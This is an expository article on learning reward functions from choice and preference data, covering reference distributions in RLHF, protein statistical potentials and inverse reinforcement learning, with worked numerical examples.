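# Learning reward functions from preference data and the choice of reference state

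## How a reward can be inferred from frequencies, and why a reference is needed

A reward function gives each action, response or course of behaviour a number measuring how good it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the simple example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. An engineer can write down that function, but nobody can confidently write one for a helpful answer or a considerate way of driving. Researchers instead record what people do, choose or prefer, and look for the reward function that would have produced those records. These procedures are called inverse methods. A closely related method in physics uses the frequency of a configuration to estimate its energy, and protein scientists build their "statistical potentials" this way.

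All inverse methods have to distinguish between options that appear often because people like them and options that appear often because they were the easiest to get. This requires a reference distribution, which gives the frequencies that would have appeared if liking had played no part. Records of choices do not usually contain this distribution, so an analyst has to measure or assume it. Two analysts who use different reference distributions can infer different rewards from the same data.

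### From reward to frequency

Inferring a reward from frequencies requires a rule for how reward determines frequency. The usual rule comes from statistical physics. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann proposed that a system in equilibrium with its surroundings occupies a state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), with temperature measured in units of energy. States with lower energy are more common, so reward behaves like energy with the sign reversed. Even in physics, the frequency of an energy level also depends on a reference, which is the number of states at that level. If one level has three distinct states and another, at nearly the same energy, has only one, the system will be in the three-state level about three times as often, almost entirely because that level has more states.

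With the reference written out, the rule is:

p(x) = q(x) · exp(r(x)/T) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability of option x, q(x) its probability under the reference distribution, r(x) its reward and T the temperature. The products q(x)·exp(r(x)/T) do not in general add up to one. Z, the normalising constant, is their sum over all the options, and dividing by it turns them into probabilities. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive this form for a decision-maker who starts from some prior behaviour and pays a cost for departing from it. As T falls towards zero, the choice settles on the best option. As T grows, p approaches q and the reward leaves no trace in behaviour at all. (Ortega and Braun write β for 1/T. In language-model training β usually stands for the temperature itself, which is a reliable source of confusion.)

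The cost of departing from prior behaviour has an exact expression, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x))

KL(p‖q) is zero when the two distributions agree. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, measured against a fair coin, it is 0.75·log 1.5 + 0.25·log 0.5, or about 0.13 (all logarithms are natural). Suppose a decision-maker chooses p to maximise expected reward minus T times KL(p‖q). Let p* be the distribution that the forward rule gives. Rearranging the rule gives r(x) = T·log(p*(x)/q(x)) + T·log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves T·log Z − T·KL(p‖p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest, at zero, when p equals p*. So the forward rule gives the distribution that best balances reward against staying close to the reference.

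People may not actually strike that compromise. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that their theory condenses the many disparate limits on a person's deliberation into one number, the temperature. This is a strong assumption, and everything an inverse method infers depends on it.

### From frequency back to reward

Taking logarithms of the forward rule and solving for the reward gives the inverse:

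r(x) = T · log(p(x)/q(x)) + constant

The constant is T·log Z. It is the same for every option, so it does not affect any ranking. Frequencies cannot determine it, because adding 1 to every reward at temperature 1 multiplies both Z and each product by about 2.72, which leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose 100 canteen diners choose among three dishes, and sixty take A, thirty take B and ten take C. An analyst assumes that an indifferent diner would take each dish a third of the time. With the temperature set to 1 and the constant dropped, the inferred reward for A is the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.333, which is 0.59. The same calculation gives −0.11 for B and −1.20 for C. A has the highest reward, as the raw counts would suggest.

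But suppose that 75 of every 100 trays on the counter held A, 20 held B and 5 held C. An indifferent diner picking a tray at random would get A three times in four. With these tray shares as the reference, A's ratio is 0.60/0.75 and its log ratio is −0.22. The log ratios for B and C are 0.41 and 0.69, so the ranking is reversed.

| Dish | Observed share | Uniform reference | Log ratio | Tray-share reference | Log ratio |
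|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.333 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.333 | −1.20 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Ortega and colleagues describe a sampling procedure that makes the reversal less strange, because its output follows the forward rule exactly. The diner picks up a tray at random from the reference distribution and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/T), where r_max is the highest reward on offer. Otherwise the diner puts it back and draws again. With the tray-share rewards, this diner keeps A 40% of the time, B 75% of the time and C always. On average, 100 draws include 75 of A, of which the diner keeps 30; 20 of B, of which the diner keeps 15; and 5 of C, all of which the diner keeps. The kept trays are therefore 60 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C. A diner with the opposite tastes, at a counter stocked evenly, keeps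 A always, B half the time and C one time in six, and ends up with the same percentages, so the till receipts would look the same for both diners.

The analyst must also assume a temperature, T. Doubling T in the inverse formula doubles every reward inferred from the log ratios in the table but keeps their order. A wrong temperature therefore makes the analyst misjudge how strongly diners prefer C to A, which is a less serious error than misjudging which of the two they prefer, as may happen with a wrong reference. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) states as a theorem that if the temperature changes while the observed and reference distributions stay the same, the utility function must change too.

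### The exchange identity

Behind the reversal lies a one-line piece of algebra. Take any function f that gives each option a number, add it to the reward, and multiply the reference by exp(−f). At temperature 1:

q(x)·exp(−f(x)) · exp(r(x) + f(x)) = q(x) · exp(r(x))

The two new factors cancel for every option, so Z and every predicted frequency stay the same. The altered reference may no longer sum to one, but rescaling it multiplies every product and Z by the same factor, which also cancels. At another temperature T, the reference is multiplied by exp(−f/T) instead. In the canteen, changing from the uniform reference to the tray-share reference corresponds to an f of −0.81 for A, 0.51 for B and 1.90 for C. Adding these values to the log ratios from the uniform reference gives the log ratios from the tray-share reference, up to rounding.

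The identity does not restrict f, so an analyst could decide in advance that C, or A, has a high reward and then solve for the reference that fits the receipts. In the extreme case, f = −r, the reward is zero everywhere and the reference equals the observed frequencies, so the choices are attributed entirely to how the counter was stocked. All these accounts fit perfectly, so neither goodness of fit nor more receipts can distinguish them. A test that prefers the reference nearest to the data would always favour the account in which nobody has any preferences. Of the two references considered here, this test would favour the tray-share one, with a KL divergence of 0.06 from observed choices to reference, against 0.20 for the uniform one. Choosing among the accounts requires information from outside the receipts, such as a count of the trays.

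People who use the forward rule to produce behaviour have good reason not to worry about this. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats exp(reward) as the probability that an action is optimal and derives the best behaviour by ordinary probabilistic inference. Because a probability cannot exceed one, rewards must be zero or below, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that any bounded reward can be shifted to satisfy this without changing the optimal policy. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, which serves as the reference, and notes that this loses no generality because any non-uniform prior can be included in the reward function instead. He is right when the goal is to control a robot, since the robot moves the same way whether the prior is kept separate or included in the reward.

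If an analyst infers rewards from behaviour by assuming a uniform reference when the true one is uneven, the value they report will include the effects of habit, shelf space and ease of access. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes finding behaviour from rewards and recovering rewards from behaviour as two queries in a single model. This is mathematically correct, but only the second query depends on how one divides the credit between reward and reference. Consistent with this, Ortega and Braun interpret their utility as a gain or loss relative to prior behaviour, not as an absolute level. An inferred reward reported without its reference is therefore incomplete, like a height given without saying whether it is measured from the floor or from sea level.

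### Preference data and the training of language models

The canteen could also collect a different kind of evidence by putting two dishes side by side, equally easy to reach, and asking the diner which is better. These records are called preference data. In work on language models, a typical record might be that a person compared a blunt reply and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, and picked the warm one.

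To turn such records into scores, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference of their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

A score gap of 1.1 corresponds to odds of three to one, so the higher-scoring item should win about 75% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these odds, as Lambert notes. The formula is the forward rule with two options, a temperature of 1 and equal reference probabilities. Side-by-side choices could resolve the canteen deadlock because the two sets of inferred rewards predict different results. The rewards inferred from the uniform reference predict that A beats B in 67% of these choices, while those inferred from the tray-share reference predict 35%. A few dozen comparisons would probably be enough to decide between them,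 provided the pairing doesn't favor either dish. If a judge tended to pick whatever was on the left, for example, the reference would be uneven again.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert's thermostat, for example, has a policy that switches the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Training on human preferences, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample responses from it and have people compare them, usually in pairs. They then fit a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score, so that the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. Finally, they adjust the policy to earn higher scores, with a KL penalty for drifting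 from the starting model, called the reference policy. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. He adds that RLHF is now only one part of the training after pretraining, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check.

Preference data are a sample in two respects, and either sample can be unrepresentative. The first is the sample of responses. In the standard setup, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes, people judge responses from the policy before optimisation. The reward model then has to score responses from the optimised policy, which may be unlike any that people judged. Some developers collect new comparisons as training proceeds, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls online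 RLHF, as opposed to offline RLHF, which uses a dataset collected in advance. Even the starting policy's responses may not be sampled representatively. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original version of RLHF trained several reward predictors at once and sent people the comparisons on which their predictions differed most. This is a sensible use of judges' time, but it makes the judged pairs atypical.

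The other sample is of people, and the inferred reward depends on who they are. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains a high reward as meaning that the majority of people think the response is good. Suppose three-quarters of the hired judges prefer a chatty answer to a terse one, while the eventual users split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model will fit a score gap of 1.1 to the judges' choices, whereas the users' choices would give zero. Hiring more judges of the same sort will only make the estimate of 1.1 more precise. In some experiments the judges are not people. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, for example, simulates its preference labels with a larger reward model. This is convenient for research because the experimenter knows the true reward exactly, but it leaves out any disagreement between judges.

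## Energies inferred from protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Most chains fold into one particular shape, the native structure, which usually has the lowest free energy. A good energy function would therefore let a computer distinguish the native structure from incorrect ones. Calculating the forces between atoms from first principles is too slow for most purposes, so protein scientists turned to an inverse method, inferring energies from how often structural features occur in known proteins. The resulting energy functions are called statistical potentials, and the frequencies come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of thousands of experimentally solved structures.

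*Potentials of Mean Force for Protein Structure Prediction Vindicated, Formalized and Generalized* (Hamelryck, Borg and colleagues, 2010) traces the practice to Tanaka and Scheraga, who in 1976 estimated interactions from how often amino acids touch in X-ray structures. In 1985 Miyazawa and Jernigan gave the method a formal theory. For each pair of amino acid types, they compared the number of contacts with the number that random mixing would produce, allowed for contacts with the surrounding water, and took the negative logarithm of the ratio. This gives 210 energies, 190 for pairs of different types and 20 for pairs of the same type. In 1990 Sippl replaced contact, which is either present or absent, with distance, so that each pair of types has an energy curve instead of a single energy.

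### From counts to energies

To build a potential of Sippl's type, a researcher takes two kinds of amino acid (or two kinds of atom), measures the distance between every such pair in the database, and sorts the distances into narrow bins. The energy for each bin is then:

u(r) = −kT · log( f_obs(r) / f_ref(r) )

Here f_obs(r) is the share of pairs observed at distance r, f_ref(r) is the share expected in the reference state, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The formula is the same as the inversion formula in the canteen example, with the sign reversed.

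Suppose 3% of valine–serine pairs lie between 5 and 5.5 ångströms apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the reference state predicts 2%. The ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is 0.41, so the energy is −0.41 kT, a mild attraction. If the reference state had predicted 4%, the energy would be +0.29 kT, a mild repulsion. To score a complete structure, the researcher looks up the energy of every pair at its actual distance and adds up the energies.

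The reference frequencies are hard to obtain. *Diverse effects of distance cutoff and residue interval* (2017) explains that they should come from non-native structures, but no database of these exists, so researchers have to model them. Three kinds of model are common.

An averaging reference pools amino acid pairs of every kind and uses the fraction that falls in each distance bin. The inferred energy between valine and serine is then attractive at 5 Å only if a larger fraction of their pairs than of all pairs is found at that distance. Effects that all pairs share equally, such as the general tightness of folded proteins, cancel out. *Prosa2003*, a scoring program described in *Splitting statistical potentials into meaningful scoring functions*, calculates its reference this way from the observed pairs.

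An ideal-gas reference treats the atoms as points that ignore each other and spread out evenly. In unlimited space, the number of atoms at distance r from a given atom would grow as r². A protein has an edge, so the best-known version, DFIRE, uses r to the power 1.61 instead. *DLIGAND2*, which adapts DFIRE to proteins that bind small molecules, gives the formula. It takes the observed count for the pair at a cutoff of 15 Å, where it assumes that the interaction has died away, and scales it down:

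N_ref(r) = N_obs(15 Å) · (r/15)^1.61

At 5 Å this gives 17% of the count at the cutoff. An exponent of 2 would give 11%, which would lower the energy of every pair at 5 Å by 0.43 kT with the same data. That is slightly more than the valine–serine attraction in the example above.

A random-walk reference models the protein as a chain of freely turning links with no other forces between them, so it still accounts for the amino acids being joined together. Zhang and Zhang (2010), in *A Novel Side-Chain Orientation Dependent Potential Derived from Random-Walk Reference State*, compared energies based on this reference with DFIRE's for four pairs of atom types. The random-walk version had steeper repulsion at short distances, and for one isoleucine–leucine pair it had a deeper valley at 6 Å and a higher peak at 9 Å. The curves were otherwise similar because both potentials start from much the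 same counts.

### Testing the choice of reference

Deng, Jia and colleagues (2012), in *What is the best reference state for designing statistical atomic potentials*, describe the reference state as the major difference between published potentials, but add that the potentials also use different databases and cutoffs, which makes the effect of the reference state hard to isolate. Park and Saitou (2014), in *ROTAS*, ran a controlled comparison using a potential that scores pairs of atoms by distance, relative orientation, and how the side chains are twisted. They built five versions of the distance term, each with a different reference state but the same 9,321 structures, cutoff and bin width. They then scored the native structures of 469 test proteins against decoys, which are plausible but wrong structures generated by computer.

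| Reference state | Native structure ranked first (of 469) | Average Z-score of native structure | Correlation of energy with model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFIRE (ideal gas) | 409 | −3.795 | −0.612 |
| DOPE | 409 | −3.810 | −0.566 |
| RW (random walk) | 408 | −3.818 | −0.617 |
| RAPDF | 409 | −3.867 | −0.578 |
| KBP | 409 | −3.638 | −0.393 (rank) / −0.609 |

The last column gives the Pearson correlation, and also the rank correlation for KBP. The five reference states fall in the same order by either correlation, with rank correlations running from −0.401 for RW to −0.358 for DOPE. The Z-score is the native structure's energy minus the decoys' average energy, in standard deviations, so a more negative value means a clearer separation. RAPDF separates the native structures best, and RW's energies correlate most strongly with decoy quality. The choice of reference state made almost no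 difference to finding the native structure, the simplest of these tasks.

This agreement has at least two causes that may not apply elsewhere. Park and Saitou changed the reference only in the distance term, so all five versions share the same orientation terms. Part of the difference between references also cancels when the candidates are shapes of a single protein. For example, changing DFIRE's exponent adds the same amount to every pair at a given distance. Candidates for one protein contain the same atoms, so if they are about equally compact, their totals shift by about the same amount and their order stays the same. If some are compact and others loose, their totals can shift by different amounts and the order can change. Rykunov and Fiser (2010), in *New statistical potential for quality assessment of protein models*, concluded from their survey of energy functions that the correct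 definition of the reference state is critical.

### Whether the energies are real

Sippl called his energies "potentials of mean force", a term from the physics of liquids for the work needed to bring two particles slowly from far apart to a distance r. Physicists can calculate this work from the ratio of the frequency of that distance in the liquid to its frequency in an ideal gas. They get the frequency in the liquid from X-ray scattering. Sippl defended his method by analogy with this result. Ben-Naim objected in 1997 that the protein versions are "neither 'potentials' nor 'potentials of mean force,' in the ordinary sense", as Hamelryck and colleagues quote him. The analogy also does not determine the reference state, because amino acids in a chain have no obvious counterpart to the ideal gas.

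An inferred energy could be accurate even if it is doubtful that it should be called an energy. Nobody knows the true energies between amino acids in a simplified model of a protein, so researchers test accuracy on artificial proteins whose energies they have chosen. The artificial chain occupies points on a grid, and two units interact when they sit on neighbouring points but are not neighbours along the chain. The researchers find the native structures under the chosen energies, treat those structures as a database, infer energies from it, and compare the inferred energies with the chosen ones.

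In *Statistical potentials extracted from protein structures*, Thomas and Dill (1996) ran this test on lattice models small enough to solve exactly. The inferred energies often ranked the interactions correctly by strength, but their values were systematically wrong. They traced the errors to ignoring excluded volume, the fact that two parts of a chain cannot occupy the same place. They also found that the burial of non-polar (water-avoiding) groups could largely explain the complicated distance curves in statistical potentials, even the curves between charged groups. If non-polar groups fill the core, charged groups have to sit nearer the surface, so the distances between them will follow a pattern even if they exert no force on each other. A reference state that ignores burial leaves this pattern in the numerator, and the formula converts it into an energy. Thomas and Dill concluded that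 the potentials of the time might have limited value in folding algorithms.

Mirny and Shakhnovich's *How to derive a protein folding potential?* reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. Thomas and Dill had used short two-dimensional chains with two kinds of unit, and sequences that were random except that each had a single lowest-energy structure. Mirny and Shakhnovich used chains of 27 units folded into a 3×3×3 cube, with twenty kinds of unit and Miyazawa and Jernigan's table as the true energies. They also designed each sequence to suit its structure, swapping units until the native structure had a much lower energy than the alternatives. In their view, Thomas and Dill's chains lacked this gap, so a small error in the energies could give another structure the lowest energy. Real proteins survive many single mutations, which Mirny and Shakhnovich take as evidence that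 natural proteins have such a gap.

Mirny and Shakhnovich preferred to infer the energies by search rather than by counting. Their method looks for the 210 energies that give every protein in the database a large gap between the native structure and a set of alternatives. On the cubic lattice, the energies it found had a correlation of about 0.84 with the true ones. Counting methods did comparably well, with 0.75 for Miyazawa and Jernigan's procedure and 0.86 for one by Hinds and Levitt. At least 95% of the model proteins folded correctly with the energies from either procedure. The search method reached the highest correlation, 0.91, in a separate test on real protein shapes with artificial sequences whose gaps were as small as those of the natural sequences.

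The less carefully designed sequences gave the better result, probably because strong design removes repulsive contacts from the native structures. Some of these contacts never occurred in the lattice database, and the search method recovered repulsive energies much less accurately than attractive ones. Weak design leaves more repulsive contacts in the data. The two tests also used different shapes, so they do not isolate this effect.

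The search method also has a reference state, the set of alternative structures against which it measures the gap. Mirny and Shakhnovich assumed that these alternatives had as many contacts as the native structure, and that every possible contact was equally likely and independent of the others. They acknowledged that contacts in a connected chain are not independent.

The disagreement with Thomas and Dill is also smaller than it looks, because errors in the overall level or scale of the energies do not affect a correlation. In the lattice test, Miyazawa and Jernigan's procedure produced a general attraction between all units, with an average energy of −1.07 and a standard deviation of 1. Mirny and Shakhnovich attribute this to the procedure's estimate of contacts within the solvent, which is part of its reference state. Such an attraction favours compact shapes whatever the sequence, but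 subtracting it would leave the correlation of 0.75 unchanged. Energies can therefore be in roughly the right order, as both studies found, and still give wrong results when a program compares compact shapes with loose ones.

Even an accurate potential is not always enough to fold a protein. When Mirny and Shakhnovich gave lattice proteins energy gaps as small as those they had measured in real proteins, none of them folded, even with the true energies. Yet for all but three of the same proteins, the native structure could be identified from a list of 200. An energy function can pass a test against a limited set of decoys but fail when a search can find better ones.

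### The reference ratio method

Another defence of statistical potentials does not rely on physics. Baker and co-workers derived the ratio from Bayes' theorem when they built the energy function for Rosetta, a structure-prediction program. Their derivation assumes that the distances between different pairs of atoms are independent, but if atom A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. Hamelryck and colleagues found a derivation that avoids this assumption and also determines the reference state.

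Programs that predict protein structures often build candidates from a library of short fragments of known proteins. The candidates look realistic over short stretches but not as a whole, and they are typically not compact enough. Let X be the full description of a structure, such as all the angles along its backbone, and let Q(X) be the probability that the fragment library produces it. Let Y be an overall feature that X determines, such as compactness, and let P(Y) be its distribution in real proteins. The aim is to correct the candidates' compactness without spoiling their local realism.

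The method takes three steps:

1. Draw many structures from Q and record how often each value of Y occurs. This gives the reference distribution, P_R(Y).
2. Keep the library's probabilities among structures that share a value of Y. Since X determines Y, these conditional probabilities are Q(X)/P_R(Y).
3. Multiply by the desired frequency of that value, P(Y).

The result is:

P(X) = Q(X) · P(Y) / P_R(Y)

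For example, suppose the library produces compact structures 20% of the time and loose ones 80% of the time, while 70% of real proteins are compact. The formula multiplies the probability of each compact structure by 0.70/0.20, or 3.5, and that of each loose structure by 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. The compact share becomes 0.20 × 3.5, or 70%, which matches real proteins. Multiplying Q(X) by P(Y) alone and rescaling would give only 37%, because the library's bias towards loose structures would remain.

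In the forward rule, Q is the reference distribution and log(P(Y)/P_R(Y)) is the reward, at a temperature of 1. The negative of this reward is the statistical potential. Of all distributions over structures that give Y the target distribution P(Y), the new distribution has the smallest KL divergence from Q. This divergence has two parts, one for the change in the frequencies of Y and one for changes among structures with the same Y. The first part is the same for every distribution that matches the target, and the second is zero here because the reward depends only on Y, which leaves the relative probabilities of structures with the same Y unchanged.

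A program can use the formula without calculating Q(X). It can propose a new structure from the library and compare the ratio P(Y)/P_R(Y) for the new structure with the ratio for the current one. If the ratio has risen, the program accepts the proposal. If the ratio has halved, the program accepts the proposal half the time.

The reference state is therefore a measurable property of the sampling procedure. A researcher who changes the fragment library, or samples for a particular amino-acid sequence, has to measure P_R again. Hamelryck and colleagues think this is probably the main reason the literature contains so many reference states. Reference policies play the same role in training language models, where the same formula appears in different notation.

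For pairwise distances, the method supports Sippl's idea more than the energies he calculated. A rigorous version would need the joint distribution of all the distances in a protein, and Hamelryck and colleagues described constructing one as an open problem. Existing pairwise potentials instead multiply separate distributions together, so their reference states also have to compensate for the resulting error.

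Hamelryck and colleagues tested the method on features that avoid this difficulty. The first was the radius of gyration, which measures how far a structure's atoms typically lie from its centre. They sampled backbone angles for ubiquitin, a protein of 76 amino acids, with a statistical model called TorusDBN, and chose an arbitrary bell curve as the target distribution for the radius. TorusDBN alone produced structures with an average radius of about 27 Å. When they multiplied TorusDBN's distribution by the target but left out the reference, the radii were too large, and the KL divergence between target and result was 0.08 bits. Including the reference reduced the divergence to 0.001 bits. They call the improvement significant but relatively modest.

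### Estimating the reference by iteration

Sometimes P_R is too complicated to measure directly. In their second test, Hamelryck and colleagues wanted TorusDBN to produce structures with the hydrogen bonds of the 56-amino-acid protein G. They described the bonding with eight counts. These covered hydrogen bonds within and between the standard local shapes (spiral helices, flat sheets and irregular coils), as well as amino acids with no hydrogen bond. TorusDBN hardly ever produces sheets, so its samples contain very little information about how often each combination of counts occurs.

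They began with a uniform reference, which in effect left the reference out, and drew 50,000 structures. They fitted a simple distribution to the counts in those structures, used it as the reference for a further correction, and drew again. The most probable structure in the first round was a single helix with no sheets. Strands began to pair in the second round, complete sheets appeared in the third, and by the sixth all eight frequencies were very close to those of the native structure. Each round brings the sampler closer to the structures of interest, which improves the next estimate of the reference.

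The target in this test came from protein G's own native structure, although it did not specify where along the chain the bonds should go. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can reach a known target, which is much easier than predicting an unknown structure. Other researchers had already used iteration for practical reasons. *Coarse-Grained Prediction of RNA Loop Structures* cites Thomas and Dill for the view that an accurate ideal reference state is unattainable, and describes successive refinement as a way around the problem.

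### What the database represents

Boltzmann's law applies to a single system in equilibrium, whereas the Protein Data Bank contains thousands of different proteins, mostly in their native structures. These proteins did not exchange energy with each other, and evolution selected their sequences. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Reveal the Effects of Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* notes that pooling them assumes they all belong to one thermodynamic ensemble, an approximation that may make the potential depend on the database. The T in the formula is therefore not a measurable temperature. Mirny and Shakhnovich call its definition a delicate problem, and report work by Finkelstein and colleagues that justifies the Boltzmann form by assuming that protein sequences are random.

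The reference ratio method requires P(Y) to describe the proteins on which researchers will use the potential, but it doesn't require the database to be in equilibrium. Whether P(Y) describes those proteins depends on which structures went into the database. Rykunov and Fiser derived their potential from 375 globular proteins, which are compact and mostly water-soluble, and left out structures crystallised with ions. Mirny and Shakhnovich left out proteins held together by metals, haem groups or disulfide bonds, so that similar forces would stabilise the rest. Both choices make the statistics cleaner but narrow the range of proteins they describe. For instance, a protein embedded in a cell membrane has oily lipids around it where a globular protein has water, so one would expect its non-polar groups to be distributed differently.

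Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue in *The dependence of all-atom statistical potentials on structural training database* that a potential meant for all classes of protein should not depend on the database used to build it. Park and Saitou measured one such dependence in ROTAS, which they had built entirely from X-ray structures with a resolution better than 2 Å. ROTAS ranked the native structure first in 394 of 444 cases (89%) when that structure also came from X-ray data, but in only 15 of 25 cases (60%) when it came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Its success rate also fell with the quality of the X-ray data, from 94% for the sharpest structures to 63% for the 19 with a resolution worse than 2.8 Å.

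Park and Saitou suggest that the high-resolution database may be responsible, but also note that blurred structures have larger errors in their atoms' positions, which would make any energy score less reliable. Blurring alone does not explain the NMR result, because another potential, RWplus, ranked each of the 18 NMR structures in one collection of decoys first. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because RWplus and the collection came from the same paper by Zhang and Zhang, and across all 469 proteins RWplus found only 257 native structures, while ROTAS found 409.

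## Rewards inferred from demonstrated behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning applies an inverse method to behaviour that unfolds over time. The data are trajectories, or sequences of situations and actions, such as the roads a taxi driver took across a city. The method looks for a reward function that makes these trajectories likely. The canteen formula does not apply directly, because a city has too many possible routes to count how often drivers choose each one. The reference is how a driver with no preferences would behave, which is harder to measure than the reference in protein science, where a researcher can draw thousands of samples from a fragment library.

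Early methods assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and looked for a reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Real demonstrations also contain mistakes, so there may be no reward that makes them both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

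Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by predicting a probability for every route instead of a single best one. They described a route ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed its reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(ζ), with unknown weights θ.

The method first requires the predicted routes to have the same average features as the observed ones:

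Σ P(ζ) · f(ζ) = observed average features

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, any distribution that meets this condition earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Many distributions meet it, however. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ)·log P(ζ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Their reason is that any other choice would favour some routes over others without support from the features. The solution has an exponential form:

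P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

A computer can find the weights by starting from a guess and using gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. For each weight, the gradient is the observed average of the feature minus the average that the current weights predict. Suppose there are three routes, with zero, one and two left turns, and drivers average half a left turn per trip. If the weight on left turns starts at zero, each route has a probability of one third and the model predicts one left turn per trip. The gradient is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, so the weight should fall. The prediction matches the data at a weight of −0.83, which gives the routes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 and suggests that the drivers dislike left turns.

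A real road network has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each junction. It then works forwards to calculate how often drivers would use each road under the model, which gives the predicted features.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On trips withheld from training, the model's preferred route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing method's route. The model predicts routes well, but by the exchange identity, a different reward with a different reference could have predicted exactly the same routes.

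### What the uniform reference assumes

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has an implicit reference. The entropy of a distribution P over N possible routes equals log N minus the KL divergence from P to the uniform distribution, so maximizing entropy is the same as staying as close as possible to a reference that gives every route a probability of 1/N. As Ziebart and colleagues note, plans with equal rewards therefore have equal probabilities. When actions have uncertain outcomes, their approximate formula also multiplies each path's probability by the probabilities of those outcomes. The reference then includes the environment's randomness, but still not the person's habits.

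"Uniform" can also mean uniform over whole routes or uniform over the turns at each junction. In an example from the same paper, a driver going from A to B can take a direct road or one that later forks into two, so there are three routes. If all three are equally rewarding, the maximum-entropy model gives each a probability of one third. An older model applies the exponential rule separately at each junction, and gives the unforked route 50% and the other two 25% each. If real drivers split 50/25/25, an analyst who assumes uniformity over routes will infer that the unforked route has a reward higher by log 2 (about 0.69) than each of the others, while one who assumes uniformity over turns will infer no preference.

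Ziebart and colleagues treat the junction-by-junction result as a defect, partly because the probabilities change for the return trip from B to A. This is a good objection if drivers compare whole routes before setting off, but the older model may be more accurate for drivers who decide at each junction. In the taxi study, they also departed from a uniform reference over all routes by considering only a fixed class of "reasonably good paths". This made the computation faster and limited routes that go round in circles, but gave every other route a reference probability of zero.

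### Making the reference explicit

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the uniform distribution with one that the analyst specifies. Let Q(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under some baseline policy. Their method finds the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from Q whose average features match the demonstrations, and the solution is:

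P(τ) = Q(τ) · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

This is the forward rule at a temperature of 1, with the baseline as the reference. Changing only the baseline is enough to reverse the conclusion about left turns, as the table shows with the observed average fixed at half a left turn per trip.

| Baseline shares of routes with 0, 1 and 2 left turns | Left turns per trip under the baseline | Inferred weight on left turns |
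|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.00 | −0.83 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.25 | +0.62 |

If drivers without preferences would rarely turn left, perhaps because few left turns are legal, then an average of half a left turn per trip suggests that the observed drivers seek out left turns.

Boularias and colleagues require the features to match only within a tolerance, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. When the baseline's own features already fall within the tolerance, the distribution closest to the baseline is the baseline itself, so every weight is zero. With few demonstrations, the method therefore tends to attribute no preferences to the person, where having no preferences means behaving like whichever baseline the analyst chose.

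They introduced a baseline because robots often lack an accurate model of how the world responds to their actions. The probability Q(τ) is the product of D(τ), for the world's responses, and U(τ), for the baseline policy's choices. A researcher can collect trajectories with any convenient policy π and weight each one by U(τ)/π(τ) times its exponentiated reward. D(τ) affects the collected trajectories and the target distribution equally, so it cancels and the researcher doesn't need to know it. A programmer who left out the ratio U(τ)/π(τ) would make π the reference instead of the baseline policy, perhaps without noticing.

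The method worked well in the experiments. In a children's game where the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, it used ten recorded human demonstrations and 290 features. The policy trained on the inferred reward caught the ball every time once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories. None of the experiments varied the baseline, so they do not show how much the inferred rewards depend on it.

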